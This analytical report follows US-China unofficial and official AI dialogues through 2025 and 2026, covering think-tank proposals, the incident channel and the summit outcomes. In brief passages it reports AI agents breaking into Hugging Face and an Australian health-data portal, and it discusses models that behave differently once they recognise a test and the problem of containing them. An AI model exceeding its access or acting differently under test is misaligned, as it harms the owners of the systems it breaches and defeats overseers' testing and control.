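The National Committee on United States-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the Chinese. Xiao and her I-AIIG colleague Liang Zheng took part. The discussions were off the record, but the delegations published joint recommendations on chips, AI and wireless networks.

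On AI, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), they recommended that the two governments:

- agree not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
- support global AI summits and joint initiatives on red lines, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks
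- begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on tests whose results both countries can use
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading AI laboratories and safety experts, protected from political pressure
- consider joint research in less sensitive fields such as health care
- discuss rules and cooperation on data for training AI

The first recommendation addresses deliberate attacks by governments, which the Brookings-CISS agenda on non-state actors leaves out. But neither country could easily verify that the other was keeping this promise, since an attacker can conceal its role by using criminals or computers in other countries. The dialogue on loss of control would be easier to start, though the labs could hardly avoid political pressure, because their governments control travel, chips and much of their legal environment. Neither list of delegates includes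 a leading AI laboratory.

The published agreed text gives officials something they can use immediately and lets outsiders check later whether governments took it up, but it doesn't record who disagreed or why. Agreement among the delegates is also a poor guide to what governments will accept. The Americans, for example, endorsed permits for advanced chips in uses without national security implications, and an exchange that would help remove companies from control lists, although Washington had refused to negotiate over such controls a year earlier.

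Brookings and CISS instead published separate glossaries. Readers can see exactly where the definitions differ, but officials who want a joint proposal have to write it themselves. The two institutions' long series of meetings also lets the experts return to a difficult case with many of the same people, which is harder in a dialogue that has to finish an agreed text in four days.

### Talking to Europe

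CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, held four rounds of talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. The experts listed common risks, then worked through two military cases. In the first, an AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. The experts found that poor training data could cause the error and that a lack of common procedures between countries could make the crisis worse. In the second, an AI weapon has unintended effects on land, and the experts had to decide how far the designers, the operators and those overseeing the decision were responsible.

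CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that participants recommended starting with technical problems, such as biased algorithms and unreliable systems, and exchanging information about incidents. They also wanted to slow down decisions that rely on AI at critical moments, so that people have time to judge them. This is sensible, but hard to do in battle if the enemy does not slow down too.

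Xiao opened the two organisations' fifth round in Munich on 10 February 2026, the day before the Americans and Chinese met there. CISS (2026) reported that more than 20 experts discussed misuse by non-state actors, including whether open or closed models pose greater risks and how countries might report AI incidents. CISS could therefore take the same subject from a European meeting to an American one within a day.

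Europeans and Chinese can discuss military AI without the direct rivalry that complicates talks between Chinese and Americans. But most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, and no European government can promise how Washington would behave in a crisis. The summary also calls for officials from defence and foreign ministries to attend as observers. They could pass ideas to their governments more quickly, though the experts would probably speak more carefully in front of them.

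### A Track 1.5 dialogue with the Communist Party

Officials already attend the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, have held since 2023. About 40 people came to the third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026. They included Chinese central and local officials, scholars, and Americans from business and policy circles, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). The newspaper mentions no serving American officials, so the only officials there may have been Chinese.

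The day before, the American delegates met Wang Huning, China's top political adviser. Few participants in the other dialogues can expect such access. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told the newspaper that the format lets participants explore sensitive issues and pass feasible proposals to decision-making departments.

The meeting did not cover AI in depth. The day's agenda also included political trust, trade and other science and technology, and the published account contains no AI recommendation or worked case. Much of the account repeats the language of the May summit. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, asked both sides to reject zero-sum games and enlarge their common interests. American participants would have learned little from his speech about whether Beijing would report an escaped AI agent, but they could have asked an official over lunch.

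## May to December 2026: the government dialogue and the think tanks' part in it

When President Trump left Beijing on 15 May 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not said who would attend or what they would discuss. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). AI Safety China reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said they could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after 18 weeks.

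Neither government has explained the delay, but there were many disputes over the summer. Xiao Qian of CISS listed several in an article on 3 September. After the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

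### The September talks

By early September officials were preparing a mid-September meeting, with Bessent leading for the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026). The Foreign Ministry said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026).

The teams met in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The next morning, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Later that day, Bessent said on American television that the two sides had agreed to an "incident line", according to 凤凰网's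 *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The choice of mechanism matters because trade officials ran the meeting, while the scholars who attend track-two talks mostly know diplomats and security officials. In October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the next session would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the "competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

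### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late on the last evening. The governments would create a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China announced the same two steps in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

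The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump told reporters he prefers the term because "artificial means it's fake". The Chinese announcement still called it artificial intelligence. Experts from the two countries had been comparing definitions since 2023.

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an AI system causes a military incident, that memorandum may matter more than the SI Dialogue, because officials who deal with tariffs run the dialogue.

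### Shenzhen and the session due in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on United States-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The National Committee runs the digital economy talks whose delegates had recommended official discussions on AI testing a year earlier. Their recommendations may have influenced Bessent, but testing is an obvious subject and he could have chosen it without reading them.

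Six days later, just before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

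Trump and Xi nevertheless talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In its account of the talks, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Bessent was more definite the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first promise could cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

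Neither promise appears in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi speaks about human control of AI in general and does not mention armed forces. Beijing's account of the Lima meeting in 2024 also left out a wider American phrase about military AI, but this time Beijing did not publish even a narrow military commitment. Bessent's statement is therefore good evidence of how Washington understood the talks, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing believes it promised.

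It is unclear whether the separate AI session due in November took place. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. That was the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward date for American officials. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as due that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a meeting, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the session or decided that their talks in Shenzhen were enough.

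On 1 December, the Chinese Commerce Ministry, which had announced the first AI talks in September, accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI. It objected to the new rule on overseas data centres and to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami that month.

### What the scholars proposed

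Several Chinese scholars published proposals during the week of the May summit. Officials were reportedly already negotiating over a dialogue, so the proposals came too late to explain the decision to hold one, but they could still influence its content.

Xiao's article of 12 May dismissed a "sweeping cooperation framework" as unrealistic. She wanted the governments to pick narrow problems where the risk was clearly shared, and named four things they could do:

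- exchange methods for evaluating the safety of AI
- run scenario exercises, either together or in parallel
- compare their terms and risk frameworks
- set up ways to communicate about AI incidents

Xiao made more detailed proposals in her September article. On misuse by non-state actors, she suggested a list of critical infrastructure that should be off limits and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities using AI. On malfunctions, she proposed a joint technical group that would meet regularly. She thought goodwill would be easiest to show on broader social questions, such as protecting children and helping workers who lose their jobs. For incidents, she advised starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a proper crisis system.

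Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted to build on the two countries' existing agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. He wanted Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle, and China and the United States to extend it to other strategic weapons. He thought track-two talks were the right place to work out which ones. Sun also saw an opening in Trump's wish to be known as a peace president. This was shrewd, since Trump likes announcing agreements, but it was unclear whether he would accept the detailed risk assessments that Sun also wanted.

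Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote on 14 May that the talks should meet three conditions. First, they should be reciprocal, with both sides exchanging incident reports and testing methods rather than China simply submitting to American reviews. Second, they should cover only serious risks, so that "AI security" did not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Third, poorer countries should have a say. These conditions mostly describe what Beijing would refuse, which can be as useful to an American negotiator as a proposed programme.

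Chinese experts differed on how far the two countries should lead global AI governance. In an essay of 13 May, CICIR's researchers argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to lead the world towards an effective system. Sun explicitly rejected a "G2" in which the two would decide for everyone, and Cai's third condition suggests a similar view.

In July, Brookings published the best-developed American proposal, by MacCarthy and Schonander. They wanted regular exchanges between technical officials, and opposed negotiating a deal in which each side would accept limits only if the other did. The exchanges would cover a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would show how it tests for these risks and what it does about them, then decide for itself what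 to change. Export controls, China's open-source models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

The table compares the main proposals with what the governments had made public by early December.

| Proposal | Who made it, and when | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao, 12 May and 3 September; Cai, 14 May | Adopted in September; no public rules for using it |
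| Exchange of testing methods | Xiao, 12 May; Cai, 14 May; MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | Bessent expected it in November; unknown whether it happened |
| Shared terms and risk levels | Xiao, 12 May; Sun, 14 May | No public result; the governments use different names for AI |
| Scenario exercises | Xiao, 12 May | No public sign |
| Human control of weapons other than nuclear ones | Sun, 14 May | Bessent reported an oral understanding; China has not published it |
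| The nuclear principle for other nuclear powers | Sun, 14 May | No public sign |
| Reciprocity | Cai, 14 May | Both governments use the word; its practical meaning is unknown |
| A voice for poorer countries | Cai, 14 May | Left out of the bilateral talks |
| No export controls on the agenda | MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | Adopted for the September talks |
| No new restrictions just before a meeting | Xiao, 3 September | Not followed; new chip rules came on 16 November |
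| Senior officials together with technical experts | MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | Ministers led in September; technical staff unknown |

The governments took up the incident channel most clearly, followed by the exchange of test methods. Both ideas had support from experts in both countries and required little work or restraint from either government. Proposals that required more work, such as joint exercises, or more restraint, such as a pause in sanctions, made no publicly known progress.

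The consultant Paul Triolo had suggested that the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for. Two months later the governments agreed on the channel, but not on any red lines.

### Other reasons for the talks

The earlier proposals for an incident channel did not necessarily cause the decision on it, and the decision is hard to trace to any one of them because so many people had the same idea. Xiao, Cai, Triolo and Qi Haotian of Peking University had all suggested some version of the channel by the end of the summer, and others could have taken the idea from the Cold War hotline.

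Bessent was also the one who put the idea to the Chinese. If unofficial talks contributed to it, they may well have done so through American participants. Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Her complaint is awkward for her government and unflattering to its advisers, so it is probably sincere. It is also the best evidence that Chinese think tanks did not write China's agenda, or at least that Beijing had not adopted one from them that it was willing to make public.

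New AI models offer a more direct explanation for the talks. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in reviving the dialogue. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore had reason to worry about a capability they could not examine.

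Chinese scholars had asked for official talks before Mythos appeared, so it cannot fully explain the government dialogue. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the dialogue to be revived. In Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Both sides had also said they would continue to cooperate on AI after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025. The scholars kept the proposal under discussion while official talks were stalled, but the governments did not act until about five weeks after the Mythos announcement.

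By September, accidents involving American AI systems had strengthened the case for an incident channel. After agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government portal for health data, VOA reported. Xiao noted that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped contain the Hugging Face incident.

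Bessent's position helps explain why the idea moved so fast. As the lead American official on relations with China, he was already meeting He for trade talks, and he spent the weekend before the summit working on the channel. The leaders also wanted results, having planned up to four meetings in 2026. A hotline is easy to announce and doesn't require either side to give up chips, money or secrets.

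The unofficial talks most plausibly had an effect on China's reply. Bessent proposed the channel on a Sunday, claimed agreement on Monday, and had public confirmation from Beijing by Saturday. Chinese experts had discussed incident reporting with Americans and Europeans for months, and at least two of them had recommended something similar in print. An official who asked an adviser whether the American proposal was a trap could therefore have got a well-informed answer within hours. But diplomats may have agreed on the channel in private before that weekend, in which case the quick reply shows only that they had prepared well.

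### Did think-tank staff join or brief the delegations?

There is no public evidence that a Chinese think-tank scholar attended the September talks. Global Times does not mention one in its report, and the Taiwanese report names only He and Bessent. Governments often leave advisers out of such accounts, so a scholar could still have attended or, more probably, written a briefing beforehand.

CISS could have briefed officials through its commissioned research for the Finance and Foreign Ministries and at the seminar it held three days after the May summit. This does not show that He's team read what CISS wrote, and the research for the Finance Ministry may have been on another subject, such as exchange rates.

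On 12 November, shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Chinese research institutes and universities took part in a dialogue in Beijing between the Chinese Communist Party and representatives of American political parties. The next day China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, told the Americans that the two countries should cooperate more on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The Vietnamese broadcaster does not name the institutes or report any discussion of the incident channel. The researchers' attendance shows that they have contact with officials, but it is far from showing that they shaped what Wang said.

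Officials may also influence scholars. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan argued that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If Chan is right, the government talks could help track two more than they were helped by it. A Chinese engineer who needs permission to meet Americans is more likely to get it when the president has endorsed the subject.

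### What the incident channel still lacks

Suppose the agent in the Australian case had broken into a Chinese health portal instead. OpenAI would have to notice and tell the US government. Someone in Washington would have to decide the case was serious enough, know whom to contact in Beijing, and explain what had happened without revealing more about the model than necessary. A Chinese official would then have to understand the message, believe it and pass it to the people running the portal. The governments have announced the line but have published almost nothing about these steps.

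The most obvious gap is the threshold for an alert. In September it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report, and this was still unclear on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published that day, added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many warnings that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is too high, the first message may arrive after the other side has decided that it is under attack.

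Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. The distinction is useful for training staff, but, as in the hospital case, they may not know at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. A government that carried out an attack would also have good reason to report it as an accident, so the channel needs a way to check claims, such as technical logs that the other side's specialists can examine.

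Participants in unofficial talks could help most here. The Brookings and CISS teams have sorted hypothetical cases by risk level for three rounds, and they could give officials separate lists of the cases on which Chinese and American experts agreed and disagreed. Qi's short incident form could serve as a first draft of the message. Jacquelyn Schneider's crisis exercises could test the whole procedure, with serving officials in the roles they would have in a real emergency.

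Other experts are better suited to running the line. Triolo thinks it will need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. In China, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory employ people who test models and could interpret a technical warning. The American counterpart would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Xiao's proposal for contact points would let these bodies begin with a few named people before anyone set up a new office.

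Triolo considers a domestic reporting duty a precondition for the channel. Without one, a company may prefer to repair the damage quietly. Experts such as Xue Lan can recommend such a duty, but regulators or legislators would have to impose it.

Protecting sensitive information may be harder than any of this. A useful warning could reveal a weakness in an American model or a Chinese computer network, and the recipient might exploit it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which they would start with limited details and incidents that are already public. That would let staff practise, but the information would be of little use to them, especially in a fast-moving crisis, when the most important facts are unpublished.

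The oral understanding on military AI has similar gaps. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also complained that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and said people should do this "homework" first. The Brookings and CISS teams have worked on such scenarios for years, but have published so little about them that outsiders could easily be unaware of the work.

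### Are the talks worth having?

After the Washington summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither side therefore has much reason to accept limits that could erode the American lead or lock in China's disadvantage.

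Fudan's researchers had placed McGuire among the American hawks who want maximum pressure on China, and he does favour tighter export controls. But he has written that agreements on AI safety should eventually place some constraints on both countries, and he thinks talks can help each government understand the risks. He is sceptical about how much the talks can achieve but does not want to end them. A Chinese official who relied only on Fudan's summary could miss a possible supporter of a narrow dialogue.

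James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that AI should be treated as an arms control matter. He told the Brookings event that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He prefers standards, principles and guidelines. Negotiators can count missiles, but a model's dangerous abilities may depend on software that its owner changes every week. This is a good reason to avoid a treaty for now, and it strengthens the case for comparing tests, which could produce some of the missing data.

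Trump's statements are a bigger obstacle than the experts' doubts. The day after the September summit, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was ahead by at least a year. In Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Yet he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint. American officials could use these remarks to justify either a serious technical exchange or a purely ceremonial one.

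The refusal to share technology need not prevent the exchange that Bessent described. The two governments can explain how they test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without giving each other the model. Matt Sheehan suggested that specialists could discuss how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test, or how to build closed environments that such systems can't escape. Better containment would protect both countries from accidents. But some of these methods also help developers build more capable and reliable products, so officials will have to decide case by case whether sharing a method counts as safety work or as help to a rival.

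Some former officials defend the talks purely in terms of US interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calling dialogue a form of "self-preservation". According to the article, which reports from a July event in San Francisco, talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. Chu added that the United States could hardly exploit China's vulnerabilities if it cut itself off from learning about them.

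This argument should appeal to people who dislike cooperation with Beijing, because it requires no trust. But Chinese security officials can reason the same way, and if both delegations come mainly to look for weaknesses, neither will say much about its own. The argument works better for general discussions of risk than for the incident channel, which will fail if the sender thinks the other side will use a warning to pick targets.

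Trump presents the American lead as a reason not to open up. But China Daily reported that by early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A small gap in scores can still represent months of work, so this does not disprove his estimate of a one-year lead. It does mean that a Chinese laboratory could soon have the kind of accident that American companies had in 2026, and Washington would then depend on Beijing to tell it.
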